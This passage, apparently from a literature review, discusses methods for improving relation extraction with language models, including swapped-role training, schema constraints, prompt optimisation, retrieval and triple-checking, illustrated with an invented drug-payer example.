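When the text is in the prompt, training has to teach the model to use the words that state the relation, not to recall missing facts. Ordinary examples may not teach this, since Lyu, Wu and colleagues' simplest classifier scored far lower when they swapped the marks on the two entities. A natural remedy is to include swapped examples in training, along with examples of relations that are easily confused.

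*Learning Wisdom from Errors* (2025) comes close to the second idea. It builds training instructions from sentences that a model got wrong. Each instruction gives the correct relation and the model's wrong prediction, and asks for a short explanation of the error. An instruction about drug D could state that the correct relation is "pays for" but the model predicted "licenses". The method is for continual learning, where new relations arrive in batches and a model has to learn them without forgetting the old ones. The model trains on each relation before being tested on it, so it is unclear whether contrasting "founder" with "employee" would help it separate payers from regulators.

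*Enhancing Biomedical Relation Extraction with Directionality* (2025) trains a model to predict three things for each pair of entities, such as type II diabetes and glucose: the relation, its direction and whether the finding is new. Each has its own term in the training loss, so if a model finds the right relation but reverses it, the direction term penalises that error specifically. This penalty would not prevent a model from choosing the wrong type of relation. The labels also belong to one biomedical scheme, so training on them does not test how a model handles paying or licensing.

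Schema constraints can also guide training. In *Kastor*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 140 million weights to extract facts that follow a pattern for describing people. The full pattern requires a name and a birth date or year. They warn that a model trained only on examples that satisfy it may invent a required value when the text doesn't give one. They instead trained theirs on whatever combination of facts each text contained. They also removed facts that the text did not state, after which only 60% of the people in the original data had any facts left to extract.

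The same could happen with a schema that requires every drug to have a payer. If a document names only the regulator, the model may enter the regulator as the payer. *Kastor* did not test this because its seven properties are all names and dates, none of which connects two entities.

Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026), in *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, also tested relations that were absent from training, but they changed the prompt rather than the model's weights. The model received five candidate relations, each with a description and one example, and answered yes or no for each. One program rewrote the prompt based on the model's errors, and another then edited the phrases that most affected the result. With Qwen3-4B, this raised the best F1 on a version of TACRED from 27.6 to 29.0.

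The score was low partly because the test was hard, with none of the five relations applying in 97% of cases. But the gain of 1.4 points suggests that better instructions alone help little with unfamiliar relations, at least in a small model. If the model said yes to several relations, the program picked one at random, so a model that accepted both "pays for" and "licenses" for the same pair would have its answer decided by chance.

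Changing a model's architecture can help even without training on the relation in question. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* compares GPT-2 with a design that represents each earlier sentence as a vector reflecting its full context. Both models were trained from scratch on small amounts of general text and then were given statements about fathers and sons. On reversed questions, the new design gave the right name a higher probability than GPT-2 did once training reached 30 million tokens. Its preference for the wrong name shrank towards zero, but it did not become reliable. On questions in the original order, GPT-2 was more confident.

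General training in reasoning has produced a larger gain. It roughly tripled Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the longest questions in Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno's test, which names relations with arbitrary letters. Because the letters had no fixed meaning to learn in advance, the gain did carry over to new relations. It may be weak evidence, though, about short texts in which two roles are easy to confuse.

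No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on sentences with swapped roles and then tested it on a relation left out of training. Researchers could train a model on ordinary sentences about owners, employers and founders, along with versions in which the entities are swapped, and then test it on payers and regulators. If the model improved only on the trained relations, it would have learned more about those labels than about roles in general.

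### Source text, schemas and checks

For many uses, giving the model the source text is a better fix for poor recall than any of these training methods. It needs no training, and in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with the invented celebrities it worked about as well as the best fine-tuning. *Latent learning* (2025) argues more generally that retrieving past experiences when they are needed lets a model use information in ways that training on it does not.

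Supplying documents in the prompt has limits too. With their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues supplied only an eighth of the documents, because models did worse as the prompt grew longer. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered accuracy considerably, which could matter for drugs with unfamiliar names. Pan and colleagues argue for training on the grounds that long prompts are expensive and retrieval can fail. The retrievers that Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg tested often ranked a passage about the wrong relation first.

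If a model has the text but still assigns the wrong role, a system can constrain or check its output, for example with a typed schema that lists the permitted relations and the types of entity each can connect. Describing the relations in the prompt may also help, as it did for one small model in Efeoglu and Paschke's tests.

*DocIE@XLLM25* (2025) describes a way to check individual triples. The researchers found that a model often swapped the subject and object, so they had it describe each triple in plain words. They report that writing the descriptions was enough to make the triples more accurate. They then asked the model whether each triple matched its description. If one did not, they discarded every triple with that relation in the document. This suited their goal of building clean examples for other models. But in a system that has to list every payer, one reversed triple would remove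 all the payers found in the document.

The invented case shows which errors each check could catch.

| Output | Typed schema | Comparison with a description | Comparison with the source text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A, pays for, D), although A only licenses D | Accepts it, since A is an organisation | Catches it only if the description says "licenses" | Can catch it |
| (T, requires, D), with the ends swapped | Rejects it if only drugs can require tests | Catches it if the description has the right order | Can catch it |
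| (I, administers, T), which the text does not state | Rejects it if only clinics can administer tests | Accepts it if the description repeats the claim | Can catch it |
| (P, benefit from, D), with the test left out | Accepts it unless the schema has a slot for conditions | Catches it only if the description mentions the test | Can catch it, but models often miss conditions |

The schema requires the fewest resources of the three and is the most predictable, but it can't be used to distinguish payers from regulators. Comparing the triple with a description can reveal that a model has contradicted itself, but if the model misread the document, both may contain the same mistake.

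Only the comparison with the source addresses that problem directly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues' method for stories included a similar step, but it ran only when two relations conflicted, and the method's overall gain was modest. Checking every triple would also cover errors that contradict nothing else in the graph, but it would require an extra reading for each triple. It would work best with a checker that does not share the extractor's weaknesses. This is especially true for access requirements, because models in Anuyah, Dong and colleagues' tests often accepted a claim after its condition had disappeared.
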